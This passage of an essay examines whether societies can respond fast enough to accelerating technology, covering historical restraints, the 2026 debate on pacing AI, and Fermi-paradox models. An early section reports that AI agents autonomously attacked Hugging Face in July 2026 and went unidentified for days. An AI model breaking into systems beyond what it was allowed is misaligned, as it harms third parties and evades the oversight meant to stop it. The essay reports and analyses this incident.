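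Automatic updates could remove much of the remaining delay, but they also spread mistakes. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update and withdrew it after 78 minutes. By then the update had crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Microsoft, and staff had to repair many of them by hand.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident shows how long people can take to work out what their machines have done. The dates come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and from reports by Fortune, Axios and the Press Trust of India.

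| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face | 0–2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 5 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them | 9 |
| 18 August | OpenAI says it has paused part of its training for two weeks | 38 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their reports | 46 |
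| By 25 September | After another incident, OpenAI announces a wider pause for its most capable models | 76 |

The attack lasted long enough for someone to step in, so human reaction time wasn't the limit. A stop button helps only once somebody knows there is something to stop, and OpenAI didn't identify the likely source until a week after the attack had ended.

### Gaps in speed and a budget for change

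Sandberg uses the term "cybernetic gap" for the difference in speed between a computer process and the people or institutions that control it. A slow controller can do more harm than good, as in the shower, so organizations often give quick decisions to a lower level. For example, if an empire's army takes longer to reach a rebellious province than the rebels need to dig in, the empire will lose the province unless it lets a local governor act.

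But someone still has to decide what the faster level should aim for, and Sandberg expects that deliberation to stay at human speed. He sees this as a second gap, between computing and the human world. Handing more decisions to machines can close the first gap but widen the second, since a government could end up making fast, opaque decisions that citizens don't regard as legitimate.

Another drawback of speeding up is that it uses up what he calls a "change budget", the amount of change that a person, an organization or a piece of software can absorb and remain recognizably the same. A change they could absorb gradually may destroy what made them worth keeping if it happens all at once. For example, a court that replaced its judges with software next week would clear its backlog, but many people would no longer consider it a court, though they might accept the same change over thirty years.

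This resembles the fixed-rate model, except that the budget limits how much a society can change without losing what it values, rather than how much it can change at all. A society could therefore keep pace with its technology and still lose something important, which is an objection to relying on adaptive speed-up. Sandberg gives no unit for the budget and no estimate of its size, so we can't use it to work out how much speed is too much.

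### When a late response is survivable

These cases show that responding too late does not by itself bring collapse. Markets and computer owners respond too late every day, and they survive mainly because something limits the damage, people or machines can stop the system, and someone can repair most of what went wrong.

The limit may protect a system without protecting everyone in it. On 1 August 2012 a faulty program at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Its computers had sent staff 97 emails about the fault before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks. Other investors rescued Knight within days, and a competitor took it over the next year. The market could absorb the failure because other firms were ready to do Knight's work, but a civilization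 has no replacement ready if its only food supply or power grid fails.

Stopping a stock exchange for 15 minutes also does little harm, since exchanges close every night anyway and nobody's life depends on constant trading. A hospital can't switch off its ventilators while it checks its network for an intruder. Nobody can switch off a virus that spreads between people, or call back a ballistic missile. A missile flying between Moscow and Washington leaves time for a telephone call, but Sandberg puts the flight time between Islamabad and Delhi at five minutes.

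A preset rule could respond within five minutes, but in this case the rule might be more dangerous than the delay. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. An unnecessary halt stops trading on a stock exchange for a few minutes, whereas automatic retaliation that night could have started a nuclear war.

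Repair requires an intact copy or record of what was there before. The exchanges could cancel trades because they knew who had bought what from whom. When the NotPetya malware wiped the computers of the shipping company Maersk in June 2017, staff reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. According to Andy Greenberg's account in *Wired*, this was possible only because a power cut in Ghana had disconnected one machine holding a copy of essential network data. A backup doesn't help when medical records are stolen, because the owner still has the originals but can't erase the thief's copies.

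Regulators have also had many chances to learn. They introduced the first market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of 1987, halts for individual shares after the flash crash of 2010, and further changes after the confusion of August 2015. Each time, the rules failed in some new way and regulators corrected them before the next crisis. They can't learn this way from a threat that destroys a civilization the first time it occurs.

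## Attempts to slow technology down

A society that can't respond any faster might instead slow its technology down. Crawford considers this objection in Erasmatazz's *Refutatio* and imagines a planet called Ludd, where the law requires years of research into every new technology and allows its use only after all the necessary protections are in place. He agrees that this would keep the Luddites safe from overly rapid change, but thinks the law wouldn't last. Technology gives its users military, economic or social power, so any faction that disliked the system could develop a forbidden technology in secret and use it to dominate everyone else.

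Crawford also considers a ban adopted after a disaster. In his parody of a Hollywood film, humans win a war against murderous computers and ban all technological progress. Centuries later they are quarrelling about gods and village boundaries again, and one group invents "atomic bows and arrows" to get ahead. In a third case, a civilization never discovers science and relies on trial and error. He guesses that China, left to itself, would have needed several thousand years to reach today's technology, but thinks progress would still have accelerated until it was too fast for people to adapt.

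### What the story of Ludd assumes

The faction has to keep its project secret until nobody can stop it. A virus is easier to hide than a fleet of bombers because a small laboratory can grow it.

The forbidden technology also has to give a decisive advantage. A village that secretly builds a better plough gets one good harvest before its neighbours copy the plough. To dominate a planet, the faction needs a technology that works quickly and that others can't copy or defend against in time.

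Finally, enforcement has to fail even after the other Luddites find out what the faction is doing. They outnumber the faction, and their law doesn't stop them from studying forbidden technologies under guard to prepare defences.

Even a successful coup would not necessarily restart the acceleration. A faction that rules through its monopoly on a weapon has a strong reason to stop anyone else from developing it, and might enforce the ban more strictly. Crawford's argument is stronger for a planet with several rival powers, each of which needs new weapons because the others may be building them. A ban that sometimes fails can still slow technology enough for society to keep up.

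### Four kinds of restraint

In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments with *recombinant DNA*, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried about accidentally creating dangerous bacteria. The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety precautions that matched the risk. The US government issued rules for the research it funded in 1976 and relaxed them within a few years as the feared accidents did not happen.

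In at least one breach, researchers in San Francisco who were racing to clone the rat insulin gene in 1977 used a piece of bacterial DNA that the government hadn't yet approved. They said they destroyed the results and started again. The pause itself was easy to keep, because it lasted only seven months and everyone expected to use the technology again.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, is the closest real case to Ludd. It bans the development and possession of biological weapons but has no inspection system. The Soviet Union helped write it, joined it, and secretly expanded its own weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, whose deaths the authorities blamed on bad meat. Western governments were suspicious but didn't learn the size of the programme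 until one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

So Crawford is right that a faction can break such a rule in secret for well over a decade. But the Soviet Union didn't dominate anyone with these weapons, and it collapsed in 1991 without having used them in a war. Its rivals had nuclear weapons, and a secret weapon can't frighten an enemy who doesn't know about it. The outcome is only partly reassuring, because a worse leak could have killed many people without making anybody dominant.

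Nuclear tests are much harder to hide than germs. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began an informal moratorium on nuclear testing in November 1958. In September 1961 the Soviet Union suddenly resumed testing, and within two months it had set off the largest nuclear explosion in history. The United States resumed testing two weeks after the Soviets, so the breach brought no lasting advantage. In 1963 the three countries signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and none of them has tested in those places since. France continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

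The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but hardly slowed the development of weapons, because testing moved underground. A full ban followed in 1996 but has never legally taken effect, because several countries that must ratify it have not. Still, a network of more than 300 stations monitors for explosions, and it detected North Korea's first test in 2006, which was far smaller than the Hiroshima bomb. From 1999 to the end of 2025, North Korea was the only country known to have tested a nuclear weapon, and it did so six times.

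The fourth case is *heritable genome editing*, which changes an embryo's genes in a way its descendants can inherit. In 2015 the organizers of an international summit called it irresponsible to try this in a pregnancy until it was shown to be safe and had broad public support. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 of the 96 countries with a relevant policy prohibited the practice. The ban has mostly held, perhaps because breaking it gives armies and companies no advantage during the twenty years an edited child takes to grow up.

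Somebody broke or evaded the rules in all four cases, which supports Crawford's view of factions. No violator came to dominate the others as a result, and all four restraints reduced the activity they covered, at least for a while. So did the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But the sample is biased in favour of restraint, because it can't include secret programmes that nobody ever discovered, and because people rarely try to hold back the technologies that give the most power. The longest of these restraints has also lasted only about sixty years, while Crawford imagines a ban failing after centuries.

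### The 2026 debate on the pace of AI

AI is a harder test, because many of the people involved think it could give its owners a decisive advantage. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell behind. It dropped that promise in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Crawford's reply depends on this competitive pressure.

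On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that chief executives and chief scientists were among those who signed. The letter, reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI research down. Mowshowitz points out that the signatories asked for the ability to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown.

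Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing whether or not the others slow down. In that situation, promises to slow down can't be relied on unless somebody enforces them. But each company may instead prefer to slow down as long as the others do too, in which case they mostly need a way to check on each other.

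Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, appears to assume the second. He gives two reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026): AI has begun to speed up the development of better AI, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He proposes three steps:

1. Every leading company gives outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, so that they can verify its safety practices.
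2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace, with government help where the law would otherwise forbid it.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals, and OpenAI soon did the same. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* praises both but reports that the evaluators haven't received the full access the companies promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

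OpenAI had already slowed down by itself. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that, besides the training pauses of August and September, the company kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's own *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says that run restarted on 28 August. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) adds that the company dropped plans to release the successor to its most capable model after poor safety results. So a company can slow down without its rivals for at least weeks, but it is much less clear that one could do so for years.

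Governments can also slow companies down. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with American export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of one of its own.

But President Donald Trump opposed a general slowdown. In September, two days after Amodei and others called for one, he told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) explains his position mainly by the rivalry with China and describes Congress as divided. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said that the United States opposes any form of "globalist regulation" of AI (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*), though Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that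 would 'stifle' AI industry* quotes him as saying "robust" rather than "globalist". The next day he said that he and President Xi Jinping of China had agreed on "some joint guardrails", but he gave no specifics (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Trump says he’ll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers*).

Many Americans seem to want AI development to slow down. In a September poll cited in International Business Times UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026), 64% of adults said AI was developing too quickly.

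### What a delay would cost and what it would buy

Amodei himself makes many of the arguments against stopping. He writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, more people will die with each year of delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), published on 30 November, he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He would rather slow down while keeping advanced chips out of China, to protect the lead that a slowdown would reduce.

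He also argues that slowing down makes more sense now than in 2023, when people first proposed it. Earlier models couldn't act on their own or deceive anyone coherently, so researchers could learn little from them about the dangers of later ones. Current models show many of the problems that researchers need to solve, and he thinks that even an extra year or two of work on these problems could greatly reduce the risk.

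Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, also treats the length of the American lead over China as the limit on what one country can do alone. But he doesn't think the safety work can be finished in that time. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland 2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the lead. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China refused, he would resume research, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead.

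Mowshowitz would also like Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. If he would, his objection is about competition, and a verifiable treaty would resolve it. If he would still object, he thinks the lost benefits or his confidence in building AI safely are reason enough to continue, so no treaty would change his mind.

The proposals became more specific in November, when Amodei recommended a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new leading model to help build more capable ones. Anthropic would wait 14 days as an experiment, and it postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Lifland estimated how much such waiting periods would delay two milestones if they applied to every improved model.

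| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |

These are medians from the group's own model, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is large. In the model, the six-week postponement gains only two or three days because the company's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks that figure is slightly too low.

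A waiting period sets a minimum for Ord's generation time, so a law requiring one would rule out a singularity if it were consistently enforced. But a 60-day wait still allows up to six generations a year, each of which could be a large improvement. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, finds Anthropic's 14 days almost laughably short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström 2026), he supposes that AI needs six more generations to reach a critical level. Six 14-day waits total 84 days. He compares the situation to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down a little doesn't help and the driver has to stop.

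Slowdowns are also hard to verify. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the postponed training, and that the company itself decides which research counts as safety work and so is exempt from the wait. The blogger still believes Anthropic postponed something, because its stock-market prospectus mentioned a delay and false statements there carry legal risk.

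Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that companies agree to cap their models' capabilities until they can monitor the models better. One possible measure of capability is how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. But Exame points out that companies use different data, and that later training can make a model more capable without changing this score. In DigiconAsia's *Should the world slow down frontier AI-rivalry amid unpredictable risks?*, two Anthropic leaders say that verification would be harder than in traditional arms control. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground on other continents, but a data centre training a forbidden model looks from outside much like one answering customers' questions.

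AI may therefore fit the story of Ludd better than any of the older cases. If a small lead in AI lets its owner build better AI sooner, the lead could grow, and a secret project might gain a decisive advantage this way. But training a leading model takes a huge number of specialized chips that few companies can make. A faction on Ludd would also have to hide a power station's worth of electricity use, much more than a germ laboratory needs.

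### How long "eventually" is

Crawford's argument only requires that restraint fail eventually. If restraint has a constant 0.1% chance of failing each year, the chance that it has failed is about 10% after a century, 63% after 1,000 years and 99.995% after 10,000. Any constant chance, however small, makes failure certain in the long run. This is the best argument for Crawford's pessimism about Ludd, and it holds even if the Luddites are careful.

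The yearly chance need not stay constant, however. Let pₙ be the chance that restraint fails in year n if it has held until then. The probability that it lasts forever is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

If no single year makes failure certain, this product is above zero exactly when the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is finite. Suppose the chance of failure is 1% in the first year and falls by a twentieth each year after that. The sum is then 0.2, and restraint has about an 82% chance of lasting forever, even though it could fail in any year.

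If the yearly chances of failure fall more slowly, their sum can be infinite. With a chance of 1% in the first year, half a percent in the second, a third of a percent in the third and so on, failure is certain eventually. But the chance of failing within the first 1,000 years is only about 7%, and it takes roughly 10³⁰ years to reach 50%, while the universe is about 10¹⁰ years old. Failure can therefore be certain eventually without being likely within any period that matters.

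To make his conclusion hold for every civilization, Crawford would have to show that the yearly chances never fall fast enough for their sum to stay finite. He suggests they might not, because people forget the disaster that led to the ban. The chances might even rise if permitted research makes the forbidden technology cheaper to build. But monitoring can improve, and after a few generations people may be so used to a rule that hardly anybody wants to break it. We have no data on this, because no restraint on Earth has lasted nearly long enough.

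Restraint also may not have to last forever. If a society needs 100 years to prepare for a technology, or if the pace of change levels off naturally by then, restraint with a 0.1% chance of failing each year has a 90% chance of lasting that long. A failure isn't always final, either. The pause in nuclear testing collapsed in 1961, but two years later the same countries signed a treaty that they have kept ever since.

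### Whether slower is safer

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and the economist Philip Trammell argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) that faster growth usually lowers the total risk of a catastrophe that ends civilization, even if it raises the risk in the short run. Their first reason is that a faster-growing society spends less time at each level of technology. If civilization has to pass through a dangerous stage that lasts 100 years, with a 0.1% risk of destruction each year, the total risk is about 9.5%. At twice the speed, the stage lasts 50 years and the total risk is about 4.9%. If a society stops partway through the stage and stays there, it faces the same risk every year, and its total risk approaches 100%.

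Their second reason is that people are willing to give up more for safety as they get richer, because they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose if civilization ends. If governments choose policies well, the yearly risk first rises with technology and then falls, and faster growth brings the safe period closer.

The first reason works only if the yearly risk depends on the level of technology and hardly at all on the speed of change, but Crawford's argument is about speed. If moving twice as fast also doubles the yearly risk, the total risk stays at about 9.5%, because the stage lasts half as long. If it quadruples the yearly risk, the total rises to about 18%. If the yearly risk is proportional to the speed raised to the power k, the total is roughly proportional to the speed raised to the power k − 1, so going faster lowers the total risk when k is below 1 and raises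 it when k is above 1. Aschenbrenner and Trammell say that their conclusion can fail if acceleration itself adds enough risk or if policy is bad enough.

Response delays affect their second reason too. A government that takes ten years to pass a safety law sets its spending for the dangers of ten years earlier, and the faster technology grows, the further that spending is from what people need. Even *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which warns that human decisions would struggle to keep up with very rapid progress, does not claim that such progress would be worse than progress at the usual pace.

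Nobody knows the value of k, and it probably differs between technologies. Old nuclear arsenals are dangerous every year even if nobody improves them, so a society would be safer if it could make them unnecessary sooner. Engineered viruses are more dangerous when new ones appear faster than defenders can study them. A society can hold back virus designs while speeding up work on vaccines and air filters. Anthropic's waiting period is a small attempt at this, since the company can use a new model for safety research from the first day.

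## What the absence of visible alien civilizations can show

The only observation that concerns civilizations beyond Earth is that nobody has seen any of them.

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked some colleagues at Los Alamos where everybody was. The galaxy is so old and has so many stars that other civilizations should have had many chances to arise and spread. The astronomer Michael Hart gave this puzzle, the Fermi paradox, its most influential form in 1975. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) recounts that Hart started from what he called Fact A, that there are no visitors from other worlds on Earth. Long-lived civilizations would have had time to colonize the galaxy, so evidently none has. Fact A is harder to explain than a lack of radio signals, because settlers could have arrived at any time in the last few billion years, whereas we can detect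 only signals that reach us now.

### Crawford's estimate

Crawford describes his own version, which he worked out for a lecture in the 1970s, in Erasmatazz's main essay. He assumed that 1% of the galaxy's 200 billion stars have planets, 1% of those planets develop life, 1% of those develop intelligence, and 1% of the resulting civilizations become able to travel between stars. That leaves 2,000 starfaring civilizations. Travelling at 1% of the speed of light and spending a thousand years on each new planet, a single one could fill the galaxy in less than 100 million years. Since none has, he concluded that no civilization ever reaches the stage of interstellar travel. He later explained this with his argument about acceleration.

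The number 2,000 depends heavily on the guesses. Astronomers now think that most stars have planets, which alone raises the total to about 200,000. But nobody has the evidence to tell whether the other three chances are one in 100 or one in 10,000. If each is one in 10,000, the total drops to 0.2, and we should expect an empty galaxy.

The last 1% in his estimate already assumes that 99% of civilizations never become starfaring. So a danger that destroys 99 out of 100 civilizations doesn't explain why we see none, because it still leaves 2,000. By his figures, the explanation requires that fewer than one civilization in 200,000 become starfaring.

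For response delays to explain why we see no alien civilizations, the failure also has to come early. A civilization that lasts long enough to settle a hundred planets may be hard to destroy, since a virus on one planet doesn't infect the others. Every civilization would therefore have to fail after inventing dangerous technology but before founding its first independent colonies. Crawford argues only that each civilization must eventually respond too late, which doesn't imply that this happens so early.

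### Replacing guesses with ranges

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, trace the puzzle to multiplying single best guesses as if each were certain. Estimates like Crawford's follow the Drake equation, which multiplies the rate at which stars form by a series of fractions (stars with planets, planets with life and so on) and by the average time a civilization stays detectable.

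"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" illustrates the error with nine unknown chances, which multiply to give the chance that a civilization arises at a given star. Each could be anything from 0 to 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the best guess for the product is one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that gives 100 civilizations, and the chance of an empty galaxy is less than one in 10⁴³. But if a computer draws each of the nine chances at random from its range, the galaxy comes out empty about 21% of the time. The average is still 100 civilizations because a few draws with many high numbers produce huge totals, but in many other draws one or two very low numbers leave the galaxy empty.

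The real ranges are far wider. Nobody knows how life begins, and if it needs a large molecule to assemble itself by chance, a small increase in the size of that molecule makes this enormously less likely. Sandberg and his co-authors therefore let the rate at which life arises vary over hundreds of orders of magnitude, centred on one origin of life per habitable planet. Their estimate of the number of civilizations in the galaxy then has a mean of 27 million but a median of 0.32. They get a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

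These percentages depend on how wide a range one considers reasonable, and theirs is very wide. But when they instead combined other researchers' published guesses for each factor, they still found a 30% chance that we are alone in the galaxy. So one can find the silence unsurprising without sharing their view of the origin of life.

This makes the silence much weaker evidence for Crawford's claim that every civilization fails before anyone could see it. Suppose someone gives that claim a 20% chance. If it is wrong, an empty galaxy is still 52% likely, so the silence raises the 20% only to about 32%. If we knew that there should be 2,000 starfaring civilizations, the same silence would raise it to almost 100%.

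Sandberg and his co-authors also calculated how the silence should change our estimates of each factor. Depending on the weight given to different searches, the chance that we are alone in the galaxy rises to between 53% and 99.6%. The median estimate for the fraction of planets with life falls by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, while the median estimate for the lifetime of civilizations falls by at most about half. The silence is therefore mainly evidence that life is rare, and only very weak evidence that civilizations are short-lived.

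That conclusion would change if the early steps turned out to be easy. If we found life on Mars that had arisen independently of life on Earth, it would be much harder to explain the absence of visible civilizations by supposing that life rarely begins. This is why the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2008 that he hoped the search for extraterrestrial life would find nothing.

### Two other ways to read the silence

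One argument makes the silence stronger evidence that civilizations fail after reaching our stage. Suppose that one possible galaxy has a single civilization that reaches our stage, while another has a thousand that reach it and then all fail. Both galaxies look empty. Some philosophers hold that we should consider the second more likely, because it contains a thousand times as many civilizations in our position, and we know only that we are in one of them. Katja Grace, an AI forecasting researcher, argued in 2010 that anyone who reasons this way should expect the main obstacle to lie ahead of us.

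I don't think this saves Crawford's argument. The principle favours any theory with enough observers in it, so it can make people almost certain of a theory before they have looked at any evidence. Even if the principle is right, it only implies that civilizations like ours rarely become visible. They could stop growing or become undetectable instead of collapsing.

The economist Robin Hanson and three colleagues proposed in 2021 that some civilizations do succeed. Moore (2022) reviews their work in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* and considers it a significant advance. In their model, "loud" civilizations spread very fast and prevent new ones from arising in the space they occupy, so we would find ourselves in a region they haven't reached yet. Aaronson explains in *Once we can see them, it's too late* why we see none. If a civilization a billion light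 years away expands at 99% of the speed of light, its first light reaches us only about ten million years before its ships do, which leaves only a brief period in which anyone could see it coming.

Hanson's model has its own weak points, since it assumes that such speeds are possible and has no observed civilization to check against. But it shows that the silence is compatible with civilizations that never collapse, as long as they are far apart. (It would also be an extreme case of a short response window, though ten million years would be enough for most parliaments.)

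### Acceleration without collapse

Acceleration could even cause the silence without harming anyone. Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, starts from the fact that we can only detect certain kinds of technology. Let K be a civilization's level of technology, K_min the lowest level we could detect from another star, and K_max the level above which it uses methods we can't recognize. If technology grows at a continuous rate α, the civilization is detectable for

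τ_d = ln(K_max/K_min)/α years.

The detection window is the time a technology takes to improve by a fixed factor, as in the earlier formula for response windows. Garrett assumes that a type of technology improves by a factor of one million, or about 20 doublings, between becoming detectable and becoming obsolete. The window is therefore about 20 times the doubling time. The last column uses his optimistic values for the rest of the Drake equation, which give one detectable civilization for every 100 years of the window.

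| Doubling time | α per year | Detection window | Detectable civilizations in the galaxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.007 | about 2,000 years | about 20 |
| 25 years | 0.03 | about 500 years | about 5 |
| 5 years | 0.14 | about 100 years | about 1 |
| 1 year | 0.7 | about 20 years | about 0.2 |

The factor of one million is a guess, but the result doesn't depend on it much. With a factor of ten billion there are 33 doublings instead of 20, so a civilization with a five-year doubling time is detectable for 166 years instead of 100.

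Garrett's best evidence is that, within about fifty years, much of our radio traffic moved from a few powerful transmitters broadcasting in every direction to billions of weak, highly directional devices. As a result, Earth would be harder to hear from another planet, even though we communicate far more.

The model explains missing signals better than it explains Fact A. A civilization whose technology kept doubling for thousands of years could presumably send out ships or build structures large enough for us to notice their waste heat. Garrett recommends looking for such heat and accepts that a civilization might also leave beacons that run for millennia. A few beacons would be enough to end the absence of signals. If one civilization in a hundred built a beacon that lasted a million years, his optimistic values would imply about a hundred working beacons in the galaxy today. Garrett's explanation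 therefore requires nearly every civilization to become undetectable, much as Crawford's requires every one to fail.

A year earlier, Garrett had proposed that advanced AI might shorten the lives of civilizations. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) describes this as a candidate for the "great filter", Hanson's name for whatever stops almost all matter from becoming a visible civilization. The same researcher can thus start with rapid technological progress and explain the absence of visible civilizations in two ways, either because they die early or because they last a long time but can't be detected. We can't determine which explanation is right from that absence alone.

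### Models in which civilizations fail

Other researchers have modelled how civilizations might end. Their models help Crawford's argument only if a response delay causes the end, and in two of the three below it doesn't.

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2018) models a civilization in which E people or groups each have the means to end it, and each has a probability P of doing so in any given year, on purpose or by accident. The chance that the civilization survives for y years is (1 − P)^(Ey), so the median lifetime is about 0.7/(EP). If a million people have the means and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of using it per year, the median is 700 years. Half of the remaining civilizations fail every 700 years after that. After 56,000 years, or 80 halvings, only about one in 10²⁴ is left, and 10²⁴ is roughly the number of stars in the visible universe.

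Sotos intends the numbers to be plausible for biotechnology. He counted roughly 180,000 people who had each written at least five scientific articles involving genetic techniques within eight years. He also gives a reason to expect the same danger in alien civilizations. Any life that evolves must copy instructions from one generation to the next, and copying produces errors. Intelligent creatures will want to cure the resulting diseases, and the knowledge they need to do so also lets them cause disease.

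This is the same repeated risk that would eventually make restraint fail on Ludd, and it exists even without acceleration or a response delay. Acceleration makes it worse. If the number of people with the means grows by 1% a year, the median falls from 700 years to about 210. Delay matters indirectly because, as Sotos points out, a remedy has to reach everyone before the disease takes hold. If defenders could do that, fewer people would have the power to end civilization, and E would fall.

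The weakest assumption is that E and P stay the same for tens of thousands of years. Even with constant risk, some civilizations could last long enough to spread. If founding a first independent colony around another star takes 3,000 years, about 5% of civilizations with a median survival time of 700 years would last that long. That is about 10,000 of the 200,000 civilizations in Crawford's estimate. Their colonies would face the same risk, but each could found more colonies before it failed.

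*Triggering A Climate Change Dominated "Anthropocene"* (Savitch, Frank and colleagues, 2021) models civilizations that get their energy from burning fuel. Burning fuel lets the population grow faster but also warms the planet, which raises the death rate. The outcome depends mainly on γ, the time the population takes to grow divided by the time the climate takes to change. If γ is well below 1, the population fills the planet before warming matters, while if it is well above 1, warming stops growth first. The paper's best fit for Earth is γ = 1.94.

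The simulations covered planets at different distances from a Sun-like star. Planets further out need more carbon dioxide to stay warm, and adding more has less effect where there is already a lot. Only civilizations near the outer edge of the range that suits complex life avoided having their growth cut short. For most of the others, the population fell by a fifth within a few centuries of its peak, and on some of the hotter planets within decades.

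This resembles Crawford's comparison of two speeds, but the model includes only one of them. Savitch and colleagues state that they don't model the civilization's response or its timing. The simulated people never switch to solar power, and the carbon dioxide they emit never leaves the air, so the temperature keeps rising until nobody is left. The model therefore estimates how long a civilization would have to respond. Determining whether it would respond too late also requires an estimate of its response delay, which the model doesn't provide. In addition, a population that falls by a fifth could still build radio telescopes.

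The third model does depend on response delay. Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, build on research showing that a city's output rises faster than its population. Such growth drives energy demand towards a singularity. An innovation can postpone the crisis, but the next crisis arrives sooner. Wong and Bartlett suggest that once a civilization works like one connected global city, the interval between crises eventually becomes shorter than the time needed to innovate. What they call "asymptotic burnout" is almost exactly Crawford's fourth premise.

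How fast the interval shrinks depends on the growth law. In a study of cities by Luís Bettencourt and colleagues (2007), doubling a city's population multiplies its output by about 2.2. If growth follows output, the time left until the singularity is proportional to the population raised to the power −0.15. The interval halves each time the population grows about a hundredfold, if nothing else changes. A civilization confined to one planet can't grow a hundredfold many times, so its intervals might stop shrinking before they become shorter than its response delay.

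Wong and Bartlett also don't think burnout is inevitable. A civilization that understands where it is heading can give up unlimited growth and aim for stability, which they call "homeostatic awakening". It would survive but have little reason to spread through the galaxy, so we wouldn't see it either. Crawford expects some faction to break any such agreement, but we couldn't tell from here which outcome had occurred. A published reply, *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*, argues for a third possibility, in which a civilization keeps growing with periods of reorganization. If even a few civilizations managed that, Wong and Bartlett's model would no longer explain why we see none.

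### Starting again after a collapse

In an older essay on the Fermi paradox, also on Erasmatazz, Crawford writes that aliens "always kill themselves off" before they can colonize other planets. In the site's main essay, he says more carefully that a species can outlive its civilization and return to simpler technology. This is more plausible, since many societies on Earth have collapsed without humanity going extinct, but it makes the absence of visible alien civilizations harder to explain.

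A species that survives a collapse can try again. If each attempt, from early farming to collapse and back, takes 10,000 years, and the planet stays habitable for 500 million years, there is time for 50,000 attempts. If each has only a one-in-10,000 chance of reaching the stars, the chance that all fail is less than 1%. On the 200,000 planets in Crawford's estimate there would be ten billion attempts, so the chance per attempt would have to be well below one in ten billion for us to expect no successes.

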